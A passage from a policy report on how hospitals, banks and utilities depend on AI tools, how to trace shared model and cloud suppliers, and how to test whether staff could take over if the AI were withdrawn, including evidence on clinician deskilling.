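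HHS also lists testing and an analysis of which applications and data are critical. That analysis would be the most useful part for an assessor, but hospitals don't always have to do it. The University at Buffalo's *Application and Data Criticality Analysis Policy (UBIT HIPAA)* describes it as "addressable", which under HIPAA means that an organisation can do something else, or in some cases nothing, if it documents why the measure isn't reasonable for it. The emergency plan is mandatory.

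These requirements mainly concern data. HHS describes the emergency plan as protecting the functions that keep health data secure. A hospital could therefore meet the rule with a plan that keeps its records safe but doesn't cover how nurses would recognise sepsis without an alert. Medicare separately requires hospitals to plan and hold exercises for all kinds of emergencies, but it doesn't specifically address the loss of an AI tool.

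No component of the HIPAA plan is specific to AI, so whether an AI tool gets its own plan depends on how the hospital divides up its systems. Stanford University's *Contingency Planning Policy* requires a plan for each information system at its health care component. Under a policy like this, an image-reading tool that the hospital bought separately would probably have its own plan, while the record system's plan would probably cover a sepsis score inside that system.

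That plan may not suit a failure of the sepsis score alone. When the whole record system fails, everyone notices, and managers declare downtime. If only the score fails, the rest of the record looks normal, and staff may take the absence of an alert to mean that a patient is well. A hospital can reduce this risk cheaply by having the record display "score unavailable" and notify the nurse in charge.

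The length of the outage also matters. During downtime, a hospital can postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere because it expects the system to return within hours or days. An AI service that has been withdrawn might not return for months, if at all. An assessor should therefore ask whether staff could keep using the fallback indefinitely at normal patient numbers.

Some medical researchers have begun to recommend backup plans specific to AI. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* warns that outages of cloud-based AI could force clinics back to manual methods when they have little time to make a decision. It recommends a written manual procedure for each workflow, a version of the AI that runs on the clinic's own computers, and a contract that sets the level of service. Hospitals could apply the same advice to other AI tools used for urgent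 decisions.

The federal rules may become stricter, but not soon. In January 2025, HHS proposed requiring organisations to rank their systems by importance and to have procedures for restoring critical ones within 72 hours. The final rule was due in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the date to July 2027 and now classes the rule as a long-term action. The law firm Alston & Bird expects, in *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026), that the rule may still go ahead in some form. Even if it does, 72 hours would be far too long for a hospital to wait for a tool that monitors patients for sepsis.

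### Three tools switched off tonight

Suppose a hospital loses its sepsis score, its tool for sorting head scans and its AI note-taker at the same time, but its health records, scanners and network still work.

| | Sepsis score | Head-scan triage | AI note-taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | Warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis | Moves scans with suspected bleeding to the front of the queue | Drafts notes from recorded conversations |
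| What staff would do | Check vital signs and use a bedside score | Read scans in order of arrival or by the doctor's request | Type or dictate notes |
| Extra work | A few minutes per check if done by hand | Little or none per scan | About 16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours with patients |
| Delay for patients | Unknown; possibly hours for a patient whom staff miss | From minutes to hours, depending on the queue | Small in clinics; unclear in emergency departments |
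| Would a withdrawal of frontier AI stop it? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably, at many hospitals |

**Sepsis score.** Nurses already measure temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure, so they would still have most of the information they need and could add up a simple score by hand. NHS hospitals in England use one called the National Early Warning Score, which gives points for abnormal vital signs and sets thresholds for calling for help. A US hospital could switch to a similar score immediately if it had already trained its nurses to use it and they took measurements often enough.

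The effect on patients of losing a hospital's AI score is hard to predict, partly because the benefit of such models is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a review, finds no definitive evidence that AI improves survival. Losing the score could still harm patients, because nurses may have come to rely on the alerts and to check some patients less closely.

A hospital could estimate the effect from its own records by comparing, for each of last year's sepsis patients, the time of the first alert with the time staff first ordered tests or antibiotics for sepsis. Suppose the score flagged 200 patients and staff had already acted on 150 of them. At most 50 would have depended on the alert for earlier treatment, and staff would probably have noticed some of those soon afterwards without it. The hospital could find out how soon by hiding the alerts from staff on a few closely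 supervised wards and recording when they acted.

An AI triage tool for head scans moves those that appear to show bleeding to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, so losing the tool changes only the reading order. Suppose one radiologist is on duty, 12 scans are waiting, each takes 10 minutes to read, and the last to arrive shows bleeding. With the tool, the radiologist opens that scan within about 10 minutes. Without it, the patient could wait two hours, which is dangerous if the bleeding is getting worse. If only one scan were waiting, the tool would make almost no difference.

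A doctor who suspects bleeding can mark the scan as urgent or phone the radiologist, so the patients most at risk are those with bleeding that nobody suspected. The hospital can count them by finding the scans that doctors requested as routine but the AI tool moved forward. It could then set a fallback for busy nights, such as calling in a second radiologist when more than five head scans are waiting.

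Hospitals would depend much more on a tool that replaced a person who reads scans. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* examines standalone AI for breast cancer screening and lists system shutdowns among the risks, because they could delay diagnoses. A clinic that had cut its number of radiologists after introducing such a tool would have too few people to read the scans during a shutdown. The remaining radiologists might also be out of practice, which a staff count wouldn't show.

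If the AI note-taker stopped working, doctors would go back to typing or dictating their notes. Those in the middle of a visit might have to write that visit's note from memory, but at Stanford the drafts normally arrive within minutes, so only a few notes would be at risk.

Rotenstein and colleagues provide the best estimate of the extra work that losing an AI note-taker would create. They tracked clinicians before and after they received one and compared them with colleagues who didn't have one. Access was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight scheduled hours with patients, and with about one more visit every two weeks. Among clinicians who used the tool in at least half of their visits, the reduction was 27 minutes. If losing the tool reversed the average effect, a hospital with 100 such clinicians would lose about 27 hours of clinician time per working day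 and 49 of roughly 2,800 weekly visits.

Removing the tool might not exactly reverse its effects. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to adopt it, so the adopters were probably those who expected to benefit most. The first week without it could also be worse than the average suggests, because some doctors may have booked fuller days or let their note templates go out of date. It's unclear whether doctors would see fewer patients or finish their notes in the evening.

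*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a primary care simulation in which clinicians spent 36% of a visit on notes when they wrote them by hand and 11% when they used AI. This is a much larger saving than in the five centres, probably because many clinicians at the centres used the tool for only some of their visits. The total length of the simulated visits didn't differ significantly.

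The main effect of losing an AI scribe may be that clinicians finish their notes later. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, the median time clinicians took to complete a visit's record fell from 24 to 17 hours after they began using AI, while it rose slightly for those without it. A seven-hour delay usually matters little after a routine appointment, but it matters more if another doctor has to treat the patient that night.

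These studies mostly cover scheduled appointments. A recent review, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, describes the evidence from emergency departments as comparatively limited. A hospital could collect its own evidence by having half of its emergency doctors work one shift without the AI note-taker and comparing patients' waiting times between the two groups.

A withdrawal of frontier AI would therefore be most likely to stop the note-taker, but losing it would probably do the least immediate harm. In 2025, 33% of hospitals used a generative tool to summarise patients' records when nurses changed shifts. This tool may need closer attention because the incoming nurse needs the information within minutes. Without it, nurses can still brief each other in person and read the record, but they may not have enough time if the hospital has shortened the overlap between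 shifts because the summaries save time.

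## Tracing operators' AI to shared suppliers

A hospital that loses its AI note-taker can usually find another vendor. But if several hundred hospitals lose theirs on the same morning, they will all call the same few vendors, some of which may have lost the same model. A backup plan that would work if one hospital lost its AI may therefore fail when many lose theirs at once.

The shared supplier is often indirect: it supplies the operator's own supplier. Regulators call such companies nth parties. A bank may have no contract with the company whose failure stops its payments. The risk is familiar from cloud computing, where the three largest providers account for 79% of the relationships that UK financial firms reported in 2026, according to DIGIT. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that one outage in October 2025 hit numerous financial firms at once.

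### Ten operators, seven vendors and two models

Suppose ten operators each use AI to read incoming documents, such as referrals at a hospital or payment instructions at a bank. They buy it from seven vendors, any of which could serve any of the operators. The example is invented.

| Vendor | Customers | Model the vendor uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital 1, Hospital 2 | X |
| B | Bank 1, Bank 2 | X |
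| C | Hospital 3 | X |
| D | Bank 3 | X |
| E | Utility 1 | X |
| F | Hospital 4, Utility 2 | Y |
| G | Utility 3 | Y |

Of the 45 pairs of operators, 24 (53%) share a model, because seven operators rely on X and three on Y. Only three pairs (7%) share a vendor. A survey that asked the operators to name their AI supplier would therefore find little concentration, because no vendor has more than two customers.

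Now suppose X's developer withdraws it. Seven operators lose the function, and all seven have a fallback on paper.

- Hospital 1 kept its older software, which doesn't use either model. It switches back.
- Hospital 2 and Bank 1 planned to move to vendors C and D. Those vendors also use X, so they have nothing to offer.
- Bank 2, Hospital 3, Bank 3 and Utility 1 planned to move to F or G. Together, F and G have the capacity for one more customer, so the other three have to wait.

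Only two of the seven get the function back in time. If a government withdrew both models, Hospital 1 would be the only one of the ten still working, unless the customers of F and G had also kept older software.

All five operators that failed could have passed a drill. Hospital 2 and Bank 1 would have passed one that removed only their vendor. The three that had to wait would have passed even a drill that removed X, because no one else would have been switching that day. Restoring a function with a substitute takes longer when other operators are switching too, so in a real outage it is likely to take at least as long as in a drill that one operator runs alone. An assessor should ask the substitute's vendor how many customers have named it as their fallback, and whether it has reserved capacity for any of them.

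### From the application to the chips

To find shared suppliers, an assessor has to follow each AI feature down through the companies that make it work.

| Layer | What to find out | If this supplier stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Which vendor supplies the feature, and which critical function uses it | The feature stops if the vendor hosts it |
| Model | Which model the feature uses, and whether the vendor has tested another | The feature stops if the model is hosted and the vendor has no other |
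| Cloud | Whose data centres run the model, and in which region | The model stops there, along with everything else on those computers |
| Chips | Which kind of chip the model needs | Chips already installed keep working, but adding capacity gets harder |

The model and the cloud need separate entries because the same model may be available from several clouds. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon and Google. A vendor that names Amazon as its supplier and one that names Google may therefore both use Claude. If so, a withdrawal of Claude would affect both vendors, even though an outage at either cloud would affect only one.

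The chip layer is the most concentrated, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips that frontier models run on. A failure there would also take the longest to reach a hospital. A halt in chip deliveries would matter most when many operators were switching model suppliers at once and the remaining suppliers needed more capacity than they had.

Privacy law gives operators some help with the middle layers. Under European and UK data protection law, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's permission to pass it to another company. Many vendors publish a list of these companies, and an AI developer's name on it is a strong clue that the vendor uses that developer's AI. In the US, HIPAA requires a vendor that handles patients' data to have a contract with any subcontractor that also handles it, so a hospital can ask for the names. These lists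 usually name companies but not models, and may include suppliers of features that the customer has switched off. They are also of little use for grid software that handles no personal data.

Some vendors will refuse to name their model. When testing the effects of a service withdrawal, it's safest to assume that an unnamed language model is a hosted frontier model until the vendor shows otherwise.

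### AI inside ordinary software

Operators often leave AI features in ordinary software out of their inventories because they never bought them as AI. Suppose a hospital bought a telephone system in 2022 and recorded it as such. In 2026 the vendor adds a language model that listens to callers and puts the most urgent first. The hospital makes no new purchase, so nobody fills in the form that asks about AI. The contract may not change either, and staff notice only that calls are now queued in a different order.

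The hospital can then come to depend on the feature without anyone deciding that it should. The vendor may retire the old menu that asked callers to press 1 for an emergency, or the hospital may move the nurse who used to listen to the messages. Monitoring the hospital's network probably wouldn't reveal the model, because only the vendor's computers contact it.

Even when firms know they are buying AI, many find it hard to learn how it works. Wraight reports that in the 2026 UK survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI, and 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. Firms presumably know even less about AI that a supplier added in an update.

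An assessor can get round this by asking every software vendor behind a critical function, including those that don't sell AI, what would stop working if the vendor lost access to all outside language models. This is more useful than asking "Do you use AI?", which a vendor can answer truthfully with marketing material that doesn't explain what depends on AI. The operator should ask again every year, and can add a contract term that requires notice before an AI feature replaces an older method. For the most important products, the vendor could switch the AI off in a test copy while the operator's staff watch what happens.

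### The EU's register of technology contracts

The best existing tool for tracing these chains is probably the register of technology service contracts that EU financial firms must keep under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Firms fill in the register on standard forms and submit it to their national authority. Several of the entries resemble parts of the dependence test.

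| What firms record | Part of the dependence test it informs |
|---|---|
| The function that the service supports, and whether it is critical or important | The list of critical functions |
| The target time for restoring the function | The tolerable outage, which should be no shorter than the target |
| How hard the supplier would be to replace, and whether the firm has identified an alternative | Time to restore with a substitute, though firms give a rating and not a time |
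| Whether the firm could bring the service back in-house | Possible substitutes or manual work |
| Subcontractors behind critical services, and their place in the chain | The model and the cloud |

With this information, an authority could repeat the ten-operator exercise for a whole country. It could count the firms whose supply chains lead to the same company and check how many of those firms' alternatives lead there too. Having the register would also make most of the FSB's proposed indicators of concentration much less work to produce.

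But the forms sort services into 19 types, and none of them is AI. A hosted language model might appear under software or cloud services, so an authority would have to search for developers by name. The search would still miss some developers, because firms list only the subcontractors they consider important to a critical service, and a firm can't list a model it doesn't know about. The forms also don't record whether staff could do the work by hand. Firms' registers aren't public, so outside researchers can't run the exercise.

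Most countries have no equivalent for hospitals and grid operators. New York's new inventory of utilities' AI could become one if the state required utilities to name the model and cloud service that each system uses.

### Which suppliers regulators have designated

EU authorities use the registers to decide which technology suppliers to oversee directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisory authorities collected the registers, then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in firms' critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could object before the final decision.

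The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. It includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with Bloomberg, IBM, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. Most of the others are consultancies, data centre companies and network operators. The authorities update the list every year.

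The UK has a similar power under a 2023 law. The Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the financial regulators then oversee the services these firms provide to the financial sector. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that five more followed on 17 November.

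| Designated in the UK | What it mainly supplies to finance |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | Cloud computing |
| BlackRock | Investment management software |
| Bloomberg | Market data and trading tools |
| Bottomline, Form3 | Payment technology |
| Broadridge | Software for processing trades and investor communications |

Neither the EU's first list nor the UK's nine includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But some of the designated companies belong to groups that develop AI models. Google makes the Gemini models and sells them through Google Cloud, which is on both lists. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models, and sell access to other companies' models through their clouds.

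It is less clear whether regulators oversee those models. UK oversight covers only the systemic services that a company supplies to finance, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The announcement doesn't list those services. Regulators might therefore check how Google would recover from a data centre failure, but not how long banks could manage without Gemini.

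In January 2026 a committee of MPs called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. By early December the Treasury had designated only the cloud companies. Breeden told the committee that an AI provider could qualify if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability, but someone has to show that it would. The Bank of England and the FCA have set up a group of industry and public bodies that is studying concentration among model providers, and its work may help to show this.

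Designation lets regulators demand information, which would be useful even if they never found a fault to fix. A bank may not know which model it is using, and the supplier knows which customers use the model but not what for. Regulators with powers over both could combine the supplier's information about its customers with the bank's information about how it uses the model. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that EU authorities may also reach indirect suppliers by examining how designated companies manage their subcontractors. Many of the same companies serve the UK and the EU, so regulators there could share some of this work under an agreement they signed in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) describes the agreement as a way to improve cross-border oversight of cloud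 and other technology firms.

Designation would give firms much less protection from a halt. The regimes aim to make suppliers recover quickly from cyberattacks and technical faults, but a company that withdrew a model under a government order would have no fault to repair.

### American assessments across sectors

The United States has tried to assess AI in all its critical infrastructure sectors at once. An executive order of October 2023 required the federal agency responsible for each sector, such as the Department of Energy for electricity, to assess the risks of using AI there and to repeat the assessment every year. The agencies sent their first assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) by early 2024.

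The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the assessments in December 2024 and found that none fully covered the six activities it considers fundamental to risk assessment. The agencies had generally identified uses of AI, but none had fully measured the level of risk, which requires estimating both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, so they couldn't properly match safeguards to risks. The GAO traced part of the problem to gaps in the guidance and template that DHS had given the agencies. DHS agreed to improve both, but the next month President Trump revoked the executive order that required yearly assessments.

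The GAO criticized the quality of the individual assessments. Better ones could still miss suppliers shared across sectors, because the health department, for example, has no reason to ask which models banks use. DHS could have looked for overlaps if its template had required every agency to name the main models and cloud services behind its sector's critical functions. A future template could easily add this requirement, but agencies would have to get the names from operators, who often don't know them.

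Another approach is to treat AI itself as infrastructure. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, proposed that the US government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA leading its cyber security work (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026). The sector would cover frontier models, data centres, AI hardware, and the companies that develop and operate AI systems. The group argues that other sectors already rely on AI, so one attack could spread across several of them, and that the US is especially vulnerable because frontier companies and computing power are concentrated there.

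Designation would give the sector access to federal security resources. It might be awkward to organise, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. A lead agency could also trace operators' AI to shared suppliers, which no single sector can do, by asking a few AI developers and cloud companies about their largest infrastructure customers.

Data centres are expensive, attackers have already hit some, and stolen models could do harm. These are reasons to protect AI companies from attack even if it is unclear exactly which services would fail without them. But labelling the companies critical infrastructure would be a misleading measure of dependence, because the label would cover a model that writes advertisements as well as one that a hospital needs. The label could also make it harder to order a halt to AI, because an agency responsible for keeping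 AI running might resist switching it off, and companies could cite their critical status against any restriction.

### What the EU AI Act will register

The EU's AI Act covers some AI in infrastructure, but not the uses that matter most for dependence. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's introductory text, a safety component protects people or equipment but is not necessary for the system to function. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure.

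The Act covers AI because of the harm it could do when it works badly, whereas an assessor is looking for AI that operators can't do without. A model that shuts a valve when the pressure rises too far would count under the Act, while a demand forecast that a control room can't plan without might not. Separate parts of the Act cover some AI in finance and healthcare for the same reason, such as systems that score people's credit or sort emergency patients by urgency.

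The Act also creates a public EU database of high-risk systems, but makers of infrastructure safety components register them at national level instead. This keeps a list of possible targets away from attackers, but it also prevents researchers from using the database to see which electricity companies share a supplier.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for infrastructure and the other listed uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Full national registers may not be available before then.

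A different part of the Act may help sooner, because since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on them. A vendor should therefore know a good deal about the model inside its software. The Act doesn't generally require the vendor to share this information with a hospital or a utility, so the operator still has to ask for it.

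### What developers' usage data can add

AI developers can see how much traffic each of their models receives, which no operator or vendor can. Some publish summaries, such as Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts samples of use by kind of work. In its September 2025 edition, computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up about 44% of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. In about 77% of this business traffic, businesses handed a task to the model instead of working through it step by step.

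In OpenAI's December 2025 report on business use, finance was among the largest users and healthcare was among the fastest-growing. This supports the surveys' finding that banks and hospitals are adopting generative AI quickly. Both sets of figures are about a year old, which is a long time for this technology.

Such data have four main limits as a guide to infrastructure.

- **Vendors hide their customers.** If a hospital's note-taker uses a frontier model, the model's developer may see a software company and count the traffic under technology.
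- **Clouds resell models.** The traffic that Anthropic sampled came through its own service, so it left out businesses that reach Claude through Amazon or Google.
- **Tasks are not industries.** An engineer who uses Claude to repair grid software appears in Anthropic's index under computing, along with someone writing a game.
- **Volume is not importance.** A bank might send a model a million requests a month to draft marketing emails and 3,000 to repair faulty payments. The payments would be 0.3% of its traffic, and the only part that customers would miss on the first day.

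More detailed data would fix some of these problems but still couldn't show how critical the AI is. The developer sees a request to repair a payment, but not how long the payment can wait, whether the bank kept its old software, or whether a clerk could have done the job.

Usage data are more useful for checking other evidence. If banks told their regulator that they didn't use frontier models in payments, but a developer saw heavy traffic from payment software vendors on the days when most employers pay wages, the regulator would know to investigate those vendors. Developers could make such checks easier by publishing the share of their traffic that comes through vendors in finance, energy and healthcare.

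Developers could also let vendors tag requests that support a critical function. In a partial withdrawal, a developer could use the tags to keep hospitals and banks connected while it cut off everyone else. Vendors would have a strong incentive to tag everything, so someone would have to audit the tags, probably by asking the hospital or bank what it would do without the model.

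## Testing whether people could take over

A developer's usage data may show that a bank relies on a model, but not whether staff could do the work instead. The bank's continuity plan may not show this either. American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly*, an opinion article, describes plans that look robust on paper, with manual reviews, fallback queues and escalation rules, but doubts that banks know how well these measures would work. To find out whether staff could take over, an assessor has to check what they would need, work out how long they could keep up, and then watch them work without the AI.

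### What a manual fallback needs

People need five things to take over from an AI tool, and missing any one of them can stop the work. For example, a bank may employ enough good fraud analysts, but they can't help if its software blocks any payment that lacks a fraud score from the AI tool.

| Component | Evidence that it is present | Signs that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enough staff | A rota of named people who could start within the tolerable outage | The plan names only a department, or the same people cover several tools |
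| Current skill | Recent results from staff working without the AI | The operator measures accuracy only with the AI on |
| Usable data | Staff can open a case and see what they need with the model off | Data goes straight to the model, and staff see only its answer |
| Authority | Written permission to decide, and software that accepts a person's decision | Every case needs a manager's approval, or the software waits for a score |
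| Recent practice | A dated record of staff doing the work at normal volume | Nobody has worked without the tool since it arrived |

Skill is probably the hardest of these to judge, because good results with the AI can be misleading. Wu, Belem and Fu (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their AI-assisted scores were too high. An assessor should ask for results from staff working without the AI, even if their usual results are good.

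Problems with data are easier to find. A tool that reads insurance claims might pass a few figures to the claims staff and store the original documents in an archive they can't open. An assessor can discover this in minutes by picking a case and asking someone to decide it without seeing the AI's output.

### How long staff can keep up

Staff can often do part of the AI's work but not all of it. Unfinished cases then pile up, and the operator needs to know how soon there will be too many. The calculation uses three numbers:

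- D is the number of cases that arrive each day.
- M is the number that staff can clear each day without the AI. (In the dependence test, M stood for a restoration time.)
- B is the largest backlog the service can tolerate.

The backlog grows by D − M cases a day, so it reaches the limit after B/(D − M) days. If staff can clear cases as fast as they arrive, the backlog never reaches the limit.

Suppose a health insurer uses AI to process 12,000 requests for treatment approval a day. (These numbers are invented.) Without the AI, staff can clear 7,500 a day, so the backlog grows by 4,500 a day. If the insurer can tolerate a backlog of 18,000, it reaches that limit after four days.

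If a substitute takes over after three days, the backlog peaks at 13,500, which is within the limit. If the insurer spends 30 days hiring and training people, the backlog reaches 135,000, or 7.5 times the limit. The insurer has 100 people and, at 75 requests per person per day, needs 160. It can't recruit the other 60 in four days, so they would have to be existing employees who normally do other jobs and have kept up their training.

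Fairly small changes in the assumptions can use up most of the four days.

| Situation | Growth in backlog per day | Time until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 4,500 | 4 days |
| Staff are out of practice and clear only 6,000 | 6,000 | 3 days |
| Demand rises to 16,500 | 9,000 | 2 days |
| Staff spend the whole first day getting ready | 12,000 on the first day, then 4,500 | 2.3 days |

A substitute that arrives after three days would be only just in time if staff were out of practice, and too late in the last two cases. A manager's guess at M could easily be 20% too high, so the operator should measure it in a drill.

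The backlog also remains after the substitute starts. If the substitute can process 12,000 requests a day and the staff go back to their usual jobs, 13,500 patients are still waiting. If the staff carry on for another two days, they can clear the backlog.

The formula treats all requests alike, but some patients can't wait. If 600 of the daily requests are urgent, staff can easily deal with those first, as long as they can identify them. That may be difficult if the AI used to do the sorting. The formula also applies only to work that can wait in a queue, unlike balancing a power grid, which a control room has to do continuously.

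### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The easiest test is to read the plan for working without the AI tool. An assessor may notice that the plan is older than the tool or relies on someone who has left, but can't tell from reading it whether it would work. In January 2016 FERC (the US federal energy regulator) and NERC published a review of nine utilities' plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. All nine plans were detailed, but E&E News reports that the review contained 102 pages of ways to strengthen them, such as adding battery backup for restarting the grid.

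In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through what they would do. This is a good way to find confusion about authority, such as two managers who each expect the other to order the switch to manual work. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues) distinguishes tabletop exercises from functional exercises, in which staff carry out their duties in a simulated setting.

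Not all existing tabletop exercises on AI cover losing it. The Australian National AI Centre's *AI risk and governance tabletop exercises for teams* (2026) take an hour and explore what can go wrong when organisations introduce AI without clear controls. A team could finish one without discussing what would happen if the AI stopped. Holland & Knight's *AI Interrupted* (2026) announces a more relevant exercise, a three-hour online session for several sectors, scheduled for 2 April 2026, whose goals included identifying what participants depend on AI for.

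Tabletop exercises are limited because nobody has to do the work. A claims manager can say "we'd process claims by hand" without anyone processing one. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Good Practice Guidance* supports a national programme to test "plans, structures and skills", but discussing a task reveals little about whether people have the skills to do it.

An operator can test whether staff could take over by running a drill on a copy of the system. Staff work through old cases with the AI off, and the operator compares their decisions with what actually happened. An insurer, for example, could have 20 people do this for a day and use the result to estimate how many requests its whole staff could clear without the AI.

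Operators seldom publish such drills, but clinicians did something similar in simulated primary care visits, writing notes with and without an AI scribe. An operator could also borrow Wu and colleagues' design and test staff before and after they receive the tool. Without the earlier result, the operator won't know whether a poor score reflects lost skill or a task that was always hard.

Drills tend to make the operator look better prepared than it is. Managers may send their best people, who know they are taking part in a test and have no phone calls to answer. A one-day drill is also too short to show the effect of tiredness. Staff who clear 75 requests on the first day may manage only 60 by the second week, which would cut the insurer's daily total to 6,000. The copy may also lack connections to other systems, so staff might not discover that another program needs the AI's output.

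The strongest test is a planned switch-off in live operation, with real cases at normal volume. Two good examples come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. An AI tool can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied three Norwegian clinics where doctors used a similar tool for a period and then had it removed. Doctors in both countries kept examining patients without the tool, so the service did not depend on it to continue. This does not show whether they still found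 as many growths.

A live switch-off can still miss problems. Everyone knows when it will happen and that the tool will be back. Managers may pick a quiet week, and because only one tool is off, colleagues from other teams can help. Some operators may keep the AI running but hide its output from staff, so that a supervisor can step in if staff miss something dangerous. That makes the test safer, but the test won't reveal whether other software still reads the hidden output and would fail without it.

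Switching off AI is also hard to justify where dependence is greatest. The Polish researchers considered their switch-off acceptable because colonoscopy is routinely done both with and without AI. A bank can't responsibly turn off card fraud scoring for a day with nothing in its place. It could start by running a small share of low-value payments through its older rules, and stop if losses passed a set amount.

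### Whether skill fades

The best-known evidence that AI use can weaken a professional skill is the Polish study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the tool with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

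Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4%. That is six fewer patients in every 100, although the data are consistent with a true fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 per 100. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The most serious objection is that the centres changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on examination times. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find.

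Some centres may also have had an unusually good first period. The centre with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, which chance alone would tend to produce. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advises against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with other measures, which did not fall significantly. This objection seems weaker. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20%, which is close to the 21% drop in the main measure. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, but doctors found only about 90 of them across both periods, too few to detect a moderate decline.

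Some later papers overstate the result. *Brainrot* (2026) describes random assignment in the study and concludes that AI substantially reduced doctors' ability. But the random assignment only decided which days used AI after the centres had introduced it, so the comparison between before and after wasn't randomised. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

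The Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors from November 2021 to June 2025 and compared each doctor's results before, during and after using the tool.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
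| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When they worked without it | On days between AI days | After its removal | After its removal |

Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have kept the habit of waiting for it to mark growths. The Norwegians had lost the tool, so any such habit had time to fade. If so, doctors become somewhat less attentive while they use AI and recover after it is removed.

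The trial makes a large, lasting loss look unlikely, at least for this task. Among experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of a detection after the tool was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it arrived, with an uncertainty range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, below that range. A smaller loss is still possible. The trial did not count polyps under 5 mm. The experienced doctors' detection rate also didn't rise with the tool, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited from it, but they had about 17 more months of experience by the last phase, and normal learning could have hidden a loss.

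Other evidence on doctors is limited. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the colonoscopy results inconsistent.

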